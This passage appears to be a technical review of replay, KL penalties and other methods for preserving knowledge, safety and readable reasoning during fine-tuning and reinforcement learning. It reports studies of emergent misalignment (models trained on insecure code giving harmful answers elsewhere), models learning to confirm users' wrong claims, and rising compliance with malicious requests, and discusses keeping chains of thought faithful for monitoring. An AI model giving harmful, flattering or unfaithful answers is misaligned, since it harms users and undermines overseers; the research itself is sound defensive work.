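| 1% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.0047 | 0.099 |
| 0.001% | 0.105 | 0.83 | 0.00009 | 0.100 |

The push from reverse KL fades along with the skill, while the push from forward KL stays at about 0.1 however rare the skill becomes. Replay also delivers that push reliably. One replayed example in ten shows the skill, even if the policy itself has stopped producing it. (GRPO's k3 penalty lacks this advantage, because it relies on the policy's own samples.)

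The difference appears when responses with the skill earn less reward than the others. If they earn 1 less and either penalty has a coefficient of 0.1, then at the optimum the skill remains in about 0.0005% of responses under reverse KL and 0.9% under forward KL.

That calculation assumes that the replayed examples cover the prompts on which the reward acts. Pretraining documents mostly cover other contexts, where no reward acts and RL can change behaviour only through the shared weights. Replay should preserve behaviour more easily in those contexts, which a penalty on the RL prompts doesn't cover.

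The extra loss has no term for behaviour that is missing from the data, which leaves that behaviour exposed. Very rare behaviour is nearly as exposed. Something that occurs in one document in a million would appear about twice in InstructGPT's two million pretraining examples.

### Choosing what to replay

Pretraining text is the broadest choice, but few open-weight models are released with it. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that trains a policy using separate measures of helpfulness and harm, computes its extra loss on supervised examples instead. These examples are much more like a chatbot's conversations, so they can preserve its format and manner more directly.

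Supervised examples can also cause the forgetting they are meant to prevent, if the model being trained did not write the answers itself. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL and supervised training on mathematics to a model partway through pretraining. Every recipe with a separate supervised stage lowered scores on tests outside mathematics by 5 to 8 percentage points. RL alone did not lower them, and neither did training on an equal average of the RL and supervised losses. According to the study, the RL signal kept the model near its starting distribution while it learned from the supervised answers.

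A third option is to replay text sampled from the reference model. The next-token loss then equals KL(reference || policy) plus a constant, so it pulls the policy toward the reference model's behaviour rather than toward web text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in supervised fine-tuning in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained a 205-million-parameter model on educational web text and then on mathematical text. Replaying the model's own samples reduced forgetting about as well as replaying the original web text.

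They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so they compared two substitutes. One was text from the pretraining set of OLMo 3, an open model, and the other was text that Llama produced when given only the marker that opens a document. Although Llama was a chat model, it produced text such as the start of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python script.

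Replaying the OLMo text with a next-token loss made Llama forget more than fine-tuning without any replay. Replaying either the OLMo text or Llama's own samples almost eliminated forgetting when the loss was instead a KL penalty between the original and fine-tuned models, computed on the replayed text. Marek and colleagues suggest that a next-token loss trains Llama to imitate unfamiliar text, whereas the KL penalty only discourages changes in its predictions. On Llama's own samples, the two losses have the same gradient on average, but the KL gradient is less noisy because it uses the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the sampled one.

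This suggests that a developer without the original data should penalise KL on whatever broad text is available. But the evidence is about knowledge. Forgetting was measured by accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, and most of the replayed text would have been documents, not conversations. To preserve how a model talks to its users, a developer would probably need to replay the model's answers to them.

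The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a form of replay in the supervised post-training of Nemotron 3 Super, an open NVIDIA model. The training mixture included part of Nemotron's original post-training data and answers generated by the unmodified model. Generated answers are useful because developers can aim them at particular abilities, such as chat or instruction following.

Replaying a model's own outputs preserves its faults as well as its strengths, and can't restore anything the model had already lost. It therefore matters which frozen copy generates the outputs, just as the choice of frozen copy matters for a KL penalty. Samples from the fine-tuned model would reinforce the truthful answers it had learned, whereas training on web text made InstructGPT less likely to give such answers.

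### How much replay is enough?

For supervised fine-tuning, the amount can be surprisingly small. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments on models with 41 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used twelve kinds of text, from emails to legal opinions, and made between 0 and 5% of the training mixture pretraining data. They measured forgetting by the loss on pretraining text, which after fine-tuning followed

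L = L₀ + A D^b / ((1 + Bp) N)^a + E

Here L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of pretraining data. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Larger models forget less, and fine-tuning on more data causes more forgetting. Since B ranges from a few hundred to about 9,000, even a tiny p has a large effect.

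For the smallest model fine-tuned on 30 million tokens of mathematical text, the formula gives a rise in pretraining loss of 1.8 nats per token without mixing and 0.12 with p = 1%. The abstract's claim that 1% "prevents" forgetting is still a little strong. By the fitted constants, 1% removes 96% of the middle term for mathematics but only about half of it for Wikipedia articles, where there was less forgetting without mixing. The constant E, about 0.05 nats, remains in every case. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to restarting training at a higher learning rate than the one at which pretraining ended.

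The variety of the replayed pretraining data matters as well as the quantity. In one typical run, the model had trained on only about 600,000 pretraining tokens by the time it reached its best score on the new text. But when Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of pretraining data and fine-tuned for a long time, the model trained on the same tokens repeatedly, began to memorise them, and forgot more of everything else.

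Replay can also fail because a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained two English models with 6 million parameters each, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The model with less pretraining learned Spanish without getting worse at English, while the other could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Small commercial models that developers train for a very long time may be closer to the second case, but nobody has shown this at a realistic size.

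The 1% figure is hard to reconcile with InstructGPT, which needed more than four pretraining examples per episode. One reason for the difference is that InstructGPT's code multiplied the pretraining gradient by 27.8, which also amplified its sampling noise. Bethune and colleagues also stopped each run at its best score on the new text, which limited the time for forgetting. Their formula can't be used to calculate how much replay an RL run needs, because the policy keeps generating new training text and so RL has no equivalent of D.

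### Replay during reinforcement learning

RL on the policy's own responses often causes little forgetting by itself, as Chen and colleagues found in *Retaining by Doing*, which leaves less for replay to fix. But it can still cause substantial forgetting, as the large drops in InstructGPT's benchmark scores show.

Song and colleagues ran the most direct recent test. Their RL method trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, giving more weight to answers on problems it rarely solves. RL responses and ordinary text can then be trained with the same loss, and the developer only has to choose how much of each to include.

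In one experiment, a model with 760 million parameters trained with RL on mathematics problems for 12,000 updates while replaying a mixture of web text, code, mathematics and reasoning examples like the one it had seen late in pretraining. The replayed share ranged from 0 to 5% of tokens. With any replay, the loss on held-out text from that mixture ended below its starting value, whereas it rose when the model had seen the same text only before RL. Accuracy on a set of science questions also generally improved with replay.

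The protection weakened once replay stopped. When Song and colleagues replayed text only in the first half of training, the gain on science questions lasted, but the loss on the held-out text rose back towards its starting value. A developer probably has to keep replaying old material for the policy to retain it.

They also repeated InstructGPT's comparison with a KL penalty, this time towards the pre-RL model. Stronger penalties limited the damage to the held-out loss, but the strongest also cut mathematics performance substantially. None of the penalties they tried matched replay on mathematics, held-out loss and general knowledge together. Two teams have now reached this result four years apart with different RL methods, which makes it fairly convincing for general knowledge, but neither comparison covers tone or caution.

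*Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses general data to constrain each update. The method computes an update from the scarce target data, then takes the nearest update that a batch of general data also supports. In supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and RLVR, the paper reports better results on the target task than standard training. The method is meant to avoid overfitting to a small dataset, so these results don't show that older behaviour survived.

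### The cost in compute and reward

Mixing pretraining examples into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning doubled the training time. Raising the ratio from 8 pretraining examples per episode to 32 seemed to improve human ratings in early experiments, but it made training several times slower. Even so, the whole PPO-ptx stage for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

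The proportions of replay used in newer work add much less computation. By the usual estimate, generating a token takes a third as much computation as training on it, and replayed text doesn't have to be generated. If 5% of the training tokens are replayed, total computation therefore rises by at most about 4%. A KL penalty on replayed text adds more, because the reference model has to process that text too. Marek and colleagues limited the extra computation by making each replay batch a quarter of the size of the fine-tuning batch.

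Replay can also save computation. Marek and colleagues found that replay allowed a high learning rate without the forgetting it normally causes, so fine-tuning reached its target sooner. In InstructGPT, PPO without the pretraining term diverged at learning rates above about 0.000008, while PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the rate.

How much replay lowers the reward depends on how strongly the old data compete with the new task. In InstructGPT, the reward fell as γ increased, though human ratings hardly changed. The drop was clearer when Song and colleagues used RL to train a model with 124 million parameters on logic puzzles. When they added a small amount of pretraining text to eight training configurations, puzzle accuracy fell in most comparisons. The loss on held-out pretraining text fell in all eight configurations, by 0.03 to 0.08 nats, and average scores on general benchmarks rose in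 seven, by less than 0.7 points. However, a model this small has little general ability to lose, so the benchmarks may have understated what the text protected.

In the larger model, replay hardly affected mathematics accuracy but lowered accuracy on programming problems. Song and colleagues then trained the same models on programming by RL, without further replay. After this stage, however, every model trained with replayed text during the mathematics stage had higher programming accuracy than the one trained without it, and the model with 5% replay did best.

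## Which methods keep a model safe outside the task it is trained on?

Most of the replay experiments measured knowledge and skill, not safe behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests. The most thorough comparison of ways to protect safe behaviour comes from supervised fine-tuning, where mixing in carefully chosen examples worked best overall. The evidence from RL is encouraging but more limited, and it doesn't show that a KL penalty is what preserved safe behaviour.

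### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question about lifestyle. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on bad answers in one narrow subject causes bad behaviour in many others. This is an extreme case of drift because the training examples are harmful, but the side effect is large enough to make defences easy to compare.

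*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as an open question, and reports that the measured amount shifts substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies across questions. They tried different learning schedules for one narrow dataset, but found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Changing the schedule alone therefore doesn't look like a promising defence.

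### Five defences compared

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested defences that a company could use when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets, each with 5,400 training examples: insecure code, and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They compared five approaches:

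- A KL penalty adds 0.1 times the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models to the loss. They computed it on the harmful training examples themselves.
- A feature-space penalty charges for the squared distance between the two models' internal activations on the same examples.
- Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" vector to the activations during training. The vector is the average difference between the model's activations when it answers under an evil prompt and under a helpful one. Since the vector already pushes towards bad answers, the weights have less need to change in that direction. The developer removes the vector after training.
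- Inoculation prompting uses words for the same purpose. A prompt instructs the model to be evil during training, and the developer leaves it out afterwards.
- Interleaving mixes ordinary examples of helpful answers into the training data, in this case 5% extra.

A language model scored the answers to 24 general questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Kaczér and colleagues also measured bad answers in the subject the model was trained on. A high figure is desirable there, because these answers represent whatever unusual behaviour the customer wanted the model to learn.

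Averaged over the four datasets, the results were:

| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Harmful data, no defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature-space penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
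| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Interleaving, the original model's own answers | 2.4% | 12.9% | 37.2% |

(The last row uses 5% extra data, like the other two. The paper's main comparison appears to use its 20% result there, which makes that version look slightly better.)

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the general misalignment but only about half of the bad answers in the trained subject. In this setting, a penalty on training prompts greatly limited changes on other prompts through the shared weights, although it also interfered with the task. With a coefficient of 0.03, the model learned the trained subject almost fully, but 10.7% of its general answers were still misaligned. A coefficient of 0.3 almost eliminated general misalignment but also prevented most of the learning in the trained subject.

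The feature-space penalty had no measurable effect at any coefficient from 0.01 to 1. It didn't slow learning in the trained subject either, so it was probably too weak, and a larger coefficient might have an effect.

### Choosing the safe examples

Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by selecting which examples to interleave. They first trained several deliberately misaligned models on the other three subjects, so the selection never used the dataset they were defending against. They then scored each candidate example by

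s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L_aligned is the aligned model's average loss per token on the example's answer, L_mis is the same loss averaged over the misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. If the aligned model's loss is 1.0 and the misaligned average is 1.5, the score is about 0.5. A high score means the answer becomes much less likely as a model turns misaligned, so training on it should counteract that change. This method is called selection by perplexity gap, where perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

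Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, and training on them led to incoherent answers to ordinary questions. Removing refusals with a simple keyword filter fixed much of the incoherence. The selected examples then reduced general misalignment to 1.0%, compared with 2.2% for random ones, without impairing learning in the trained subject. Scoring 10,000 candidates takes an estimated 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for a hundred fine-tuning runs.

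The advantage of selected examples over random ones was less clear in the 32-billion-parameter model. With 5% extra data, general misalignment was 4.5% with selected examples and 5.2% with random ones, and random examples did slightly better on two of the four datasets. The KL penalty reduced general misalignment to 2.8% and persona-vector steering reduced it to 0.6%, though both again limited the narrow learning. With 50% extra data, selected examples did better than random ones on every dataset, averaging 0.3% misalignment against 1.0%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences at 5% could be chance.

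Differences in response length may also distort results with interleaved data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments in which a few good examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from differences in length between the good and bad examples. When the lengths were matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. These experiments concern repair after training, so they don't overturn the results of Kaczér and colleagues, but a comparison with matched lengths would make those results more convincing.

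### What the defences cost on harmless tasks

A penalty for departing from the original model can also block useful learning. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues created OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems that redefine the operators. In the first altered version, the plus and multiplication signs swap meanings.

With ordinary operators, the KL penalty did no harm. On the three altered versions, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0–1% to 30–38%, but accuracy stayed at 0–1% with the KL penalty. All the other defences tested let the model learn about as well as plain fine-tuning did.

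That total failure is surprising for a coefficient of 0.1. Even if the original model gave the correct next token a probability of one in a million, minimising the usual loss plus 0.1 times the reverse KL would raise that probability to about 69%. An answer with several such tokens would be right less often, but still sometimes. The penalty may have slowed learning so much that one pass through the data wasn't enough. Kaczér and colleagues report only one coefficient for this task, so a weaker penalty or a longer run might have worked.

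The failure also didn't occur on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The untrained model never matched the expected answer exactly. Plain fine-tuning raised exact matches to 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty raised them to 44.6%. Persona-vector steering did best, at 48.8%, and its advantage held up in five repeated runs. The reported repeats don't include the KL penalty, so its small gain over plain fine-tuning may be noise. At least on this task, the model could learn something new without the kind of departure that the penalty prevents.

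### Penalising changes on separate prompts

The KL penalty of Kaczér and colleagues acts on the same examples from which the model is supposed to learn, so some conflict with the task is built in. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, moved the penalty to separate prompts. Their loss is

L = L_task + β E_A[ KL(π || π_ref) ]

where A is a small set of examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The penalty leaves the model free to change on the task and charges it only for changing on A.

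In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, with about 300 safe examples used to keep it aligned elsewhere. A KL penalty balanced learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere better than several more elaborate methods, including one that removed the part of each update that pointed along the gradient on the safe examples. The penalty also did better than mixing the safe examples into the training data, where giving them enough weight to prevent misalignment reduced performance on the task.

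Interleaving succeeded in the other study, and the number of safe examples can't explain the different results, because 5% of 5,400 is 270. The variety of the examples may matter more. Azarbal and colleagues found that a more diverse safety dataset worked better in the mixture, and they say some answers in their original set were good only by comparison with worse ones. They also counted any answer that scored below 80 for alignment as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues used a threshold of 30, so a rather careless answer that scored 50 would count as misaligned only under the higher threshold.

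A reader of the study suggested that the source of the safe answers also mattered. Training on the answers and penalising KL on them should have similar effects if the model's own starting version wrote them, but in this study it did not. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this probably explains the gap, because mixing made the model imitate the dataset's particular style, whereas the penalty kept its predictions near the original model's. Similarly, Marek and colleagues found that a KL penalty on unfamiliar replayed text worked much better than a next-token loss.

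Both methods still depend on choosing relevant prompts. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some of the examples, a user proposed an answer and the assistant confirmed it. The user's answer was always correct, yet the model became more likely to confirm wrong answers too, including wrong claims about capital cities and medicine. Only safe examples about greatest common divisors prevented the habit on that kind of problem, while corrections of false claims about capital cities didn't. The results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that a narrow set of safe prompts mainly protects behaviour on similar prompts.

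A toy version of the problem showed the same pattern. A model learned to colour points according to their position and a trigger word, and was then trained to reverse the rule for words about positive emotions. Its accuracy for every other category of word fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training restored the old rule for that word but did little for other words. Adding five words from one category also improved accuracy in categories that the extra data didn't cover.

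### How long the protection lasts

Soligo and colleagues (2026), whose work Kaczér and colleagues summarise, used a KL penalty to confine misalignment to the subject of the training data, but the misalignment spread after a small amount of further training without the penalty. They argue that training finds general misalignment more easily because it requires a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one subject only, and is more stable. On this account, training without the penalty tends to move the model away from the confined solution, so the developer has to keep the penalty on. A customer who later fine-tunes the model without it could undo the protection by accident.

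Keeping the defence in place doesn't always suffice either. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for up to 20 passes over several datasets, with and without safety examples in the mixture. They then measured how often it complied with malicious instructions:

| Training data | Before | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
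|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 14.5% |
| School mathematics with safety examples | 1.5% | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 100% |
| 100 harmful examples with safety examples | 1.5% | 25.4% | 64.7% |

After 20 passes over the mathematics data, the safety examples made almost no difference. This may be the memorisation problem that Bethune and colleagues found when there was little text to replay.

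Zhang, Ma and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their measurements, updates that improve the task often point partly against those that preserve safety, so many passes gradually push the model out of the safe region. Their method removes the conflicting part of each update, and they report that this recovers nearly all of the original safety without hurting task performance. They can estimate the direction to protect from as few as one safety example. However, the method still protects only the behaviour that the developer thought to include.

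### The same defences in reinforcement learning

All the results so far come from supervised fine-tuning, and they may not carry over to RL. An RL policy learns only from answers it samples, so a defence that alters those samples can prevent it from learning at all.

Kaczér and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by GRPO on 1,000 school mathematics problems. These are average accuracies on 100 new problems over three runs:

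| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| GRPO, no defence | 90.7% |
| With KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| With KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
| With KL penalty, β = 1 | 61.3% |
| With persona vector, weaker | 66.0% |
| With persona vector, stronger | 38.3% |
| With inoculation prompt | 91.0% |
| With 5% interleaved examples | 91.3% |
| With 20% interleaved examples | 93.7% |

Persona-vector steering was among the best defences in supervised fine-tuning, but here it prevented all improvement, probably because the vector made the policy's own answers worse. With the weaker vector, accuracy during training was zero, which left no correct answers to reinforce. Interleaving, which alternated RL batches with supervised ones, didn't reduce accuracy. Its small gains over plain GRPO are within the variation between runs.

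These runs measure only how much each defence hinders training. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test the trained policies for safety, and training on mathematics problems probably wouldn't cause emergent misalignment. Their work therefore doesn't show whether interleaving protects safety during RL as well as it does during supervised fine-tuning.

### Safety after training on mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues compared the safety of six models trained by RLVR with that of their versions before training, using 1,418 harmful requests from five test sets and a classifier that flagged harmful answers. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points. In two models that other developers had fine-tuned on worked reasoning examples, it rose by 24.8 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves reasoning while keeping a model's safety guardrails.

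The results are less uniform when the five test sets are pooled for each model. The table also shows each model's accuracy on MATH-500, a rough measure of how much the model learned.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers, before and after | MATH-500, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0%, 28.6% | 64.6%, 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8%, 51.1% | 63.6%, 80.2% |
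| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8%, 39.4% | 63.6%, 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5%, 15.2% | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5%, 16.9% | 77.2%, 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8%, 13.8% | 81.6%, 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8%, 25.0% | 81.6%, 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8%, 44.1% | 81.6%, 91.6% |

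The average improvement comes entirely from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model gave harmful answers to about 60% of the requests before RL, so it had few guardrails to lose. In the other four models, the share of harmful answers rose. Three of the rises are small enough to be due to chance, but the one in the 32-billion-parameter model probably isn't. On the largest test set, that model's share rose from 9.9% to 15.7%.

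The rises in harmful answers are still much smaller than those after supervised fine-tuning. But the two supervised models gained about 10 points or more on MATH-500, while the scores of the two chat models that Cho and colleagues trained on mathematics barely changed. The chat models' harmful answers may have risen less because those models learned less. Stronger evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which gained 13.6 points on MATH-500 while its harmful answers rose by only 2.6 points. However, it is a pretrained model without the safety training that developers most want to preserve.

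Lighter supervised training also does less damage. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that five supervised passes over school mathematics problems raised harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 12.1% to 14.5%. Cho and colleagues measured about the same rise in the same model after RLVR on mathematics. The two studies used different test requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the amount of training and the source of the answers explain part of the gap between RL and supervised fine-tuning.

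### Did the penalty keep these models safe?

The KL penalty probably doesn't explain the small changes. In Cho and colleagues' own runs, the penalty's coefficient β was 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the largest. A divergence of 10 nats would therefore subtract only 0.001 from the objective at the smaller value and 0.01 at the larger, while a correct answer earns a reward of 1. They also had no run without the penalty, so their experiments can't isolate its effect.

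*Retaining by Doing* (Chen et al.) offers the nearest such comparison, and found that removing the KL penalty usually made little difference to forgetting. Its measure of forgetting averaged two safety tests with tests of knowledge and skill, so it could hide a loss of safety.

On-policy training is a better candidate, since it kept models closer to their starting point in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues. Early stopping, which Cho and colleagues used, may also have contributed, because harmful compliance increased with every further round of training in the supervised results above. Cho and colleagues didn't vary either factor on its own.

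Supervised training on the same kind of mathematics problem erodes safety if it continues long enough, so the harmlessness of the tasks can't be the whole explanation. Even good training examples can erode safety. When Kaczér and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on secure code, the share of misaligned answers to general questions rose from 0.1% to 1.3%.

Whether the task is harmless probably matters in RL, because on-policy training doesn't protect against a reward that favours bad behaviour. The policy's own samples will include some harmful medical advice, and training will reinforce it if it earns more reward than good advice. Kaczér and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025) as evidence that RL can also produce emergent misalignment, and Cho and colleagues cite earlier reports of safety guardrails eroding under RL. Cho and colleagues' own more favourable results cover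 mathematics and programming with automatically checked answers, where a harmful answer to an unrelated question never earns a reward.

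## Do these methods keep a model's reasoning readable and faithful?

A reward that checks only the final answer ignores the chain of thought, so the reasoning text can drift like any other unrewarded property. People who supervise a model by reading its reasoning need that text to be both readable and faithful. Faithful reasoning matches what the model then does, so a model about to cheat on a test would mention the cheating. Researchers have barely tested whether a KL penalty keeps reasoning readable, and in one set of experiments the penalty made reasoning less faithful.

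### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case of drifting reasoning is R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek trained it by GRPO, starting from a pretrained model with no supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded only correct answers and a required format. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response.

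This happened despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. The developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. By the earlier formula for resets, these 26 stages are equivalent in the ideal case to a single run with β at about 0.00004. R1-Zero therefore shows only that a weak penalty towards a moving reference can fail. The pretrained model had also learned from text in both languages, so even a penalty that kept the policy identical to that model would have preserved whatever mixing it already produced.

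For the next model, R1, the developers first fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples. During RL they added a language consistency reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, so a chain of thought with one word in ten in the wrong language earns 0.9 instead of 1.

They tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on the same readable examples. Language consistency fell steadily during RL without the reward but stayed stable with it, so the earlier examples alone weren't enough to keep the language consistent. With the reward, scores stayed about the same on mathematics and fell slightly on programming. The method works by making language consistency a rewarded property, but it doesn't ensure that the words make sense.

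*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) measured how far the language of reasoning drifted and in which direction, which DeepSeek had not done. Across several languages, it found that GRPO pulled reasoning back towards the language that dominated pretraining. Performance fell sharply in languages with little training data. Replaying ordinary pretraining text would presumably not prevent the drift, because the same language dominates that text.

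### Language drift as a distance from human text

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask whether scoring answers alone can make reasoning unreadable. They define language drift as the forward KL from human language to the policy, averaged over prompts:

LD(π) = E_x[ KL( P_human(z, y | x) || π(z, y | x) ) ]

Here z is the reasoning, y is the answer, and P_human is the unknown distribution of what people would write. The paper leaves open whether language mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence.

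According to the paper's first theorem, RLVR sets no upper limit on drift. The proof uses a policy that always writes the reasoning a person would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Blending more and more of this policy into the starting one never lowers the reward, but drift grows without limit. According to the second theorem, drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit as long as the policy never fits its fixed examples worse than it did at the start.

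Both theorems concern what training permits, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that RLVR doesn't by itself cause drift. The contrast between the theorems is also weaker than it sounds. The limit for supervised fine-tuning depends on the largest ratio between a response's probability in human language and its probability in the fine-tuning data. If each of a response's 100 tokens is twice as probable in human language as in the data, that ratio is about 10³⁰, and the limit is finite but too large to have any practical effect.

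A KL penalty also restores a finite limit, at least on the training prompts and at the exact optimum. For a reward between 0 and 1, taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and averaging over human text gives

LD(π*) ≤ LD(π_ref) + 1/β

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy drifts at most 10 nats from the reference model. At R1-Zero's β of 0.001, the limit is 1,000 nats, which hardly restricts the policy.

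### Does readable reasoning have to cost reward?

The third theorem seems the most worrying. It states that any limit on drift can be loosened enough to allow a higher maximum reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't make the reasoning of frontier models easier to monitor during RLVR without harming performance.

The proof starts from the fact that a policy earning the maximum reward never gives a wrong answer. People sometimes do, so such a policy gives zero probability to some human text, and its drift is infinite. Any policy with finite drift therefore earns less than the maximum, and mixing in a little of a maximum-reward policy raises its reward. If the original policy was already the best within some drift limit, the mixture must exceed that limit.

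In this argument, all the drift can come from the policy no longer making mistakes. Sullivan and Koller concede that its reasoning need not change, but they argue that the policy would still have drifted. They say that on a problem people seldom solve, a policy that keeps its human-like reasoning must attach right answers to wrong reasoning, which changes what the reasoning means.

They overlook another way to improve, which is to write more often the correct solutions that people write occasionally. If human text solves a problem with probability A, the least drift at which a policy can reach a success rate of s is

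A ln(A/s) + (1 − A) ln[ (1 − A)/(1 − s) ]

The policy that achieves this minimum gives correct responses in the same proportions as humans produce them, just as the filtered model preserves the proportions of a reference model's correct responses. Its correct reasoning is exactly as readable as the reasoning of people who solve the problem.

| Success rate | Least drift if people solve it 20% of the time | Least drift if people solve it 0.1% of the time |
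|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 nats | 2.3 nats |
| 99% | 3.2 nats | 4.6 nats |
| 99.9% | 5.0 nats | 6.9 nats |
| 99.99% | 6.9 nats | 9.2 nats |

A limit of about 4.6 nats still allows 99% success, no matter how rarely people solve the problem. Sullivan and Koller point out that the theorem doesn't establish how large the trade-off is, and this calculation suggests that it can be very small.

The definition is also a poor guide to readability. A policy that writes gibberish in half its responses and matches human text in the rest has a drift of only 0.69 nats, which is less than that of a perfectly readable policy that answers either problem in the table correctly 99% of the time.

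Sullivan and Koller plan to test the third theorem experimentally but have not yet done so. They suggest it may explain why language rewards harm performance, citing DeepSeek. But the drop in performance there was slight, was limited to programming, and could have other causes. For example, when all 16 responses to a problem are correct, their rewards may differ only because of language. GRPO then divides by a very small standard deviation, so minor differences in language get as much weight as correctness usually does.

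Keeping reasoning readable may still reduce performance in practice, because training could find an unreadable way to reach the answer more easily than a readable one. The theorem doesn't cover which of these training will find.

### Small models on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller studied this but did not test any anchor. They took pretrained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with DAPO and, separately, by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. They used five random seeds for each method.

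To measure readability, they cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models then guessed the final answer from each fragment without seeing the question. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

A negative gap in this table means the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning. The last column compares checkpoints with similar accuracy.

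| Model | Accuracy before | After RLVR | After supervised fine-tuning | Readability gap | Gap at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

(The untrained models didn't stop after answering, so the first column counts a correct answer in either first or last place.)

Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop, while Llama and Gemma had to learn much more. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. The results fit that idea, but three models are too few to separate the effect of task novelty from the effects of the models' other differences.

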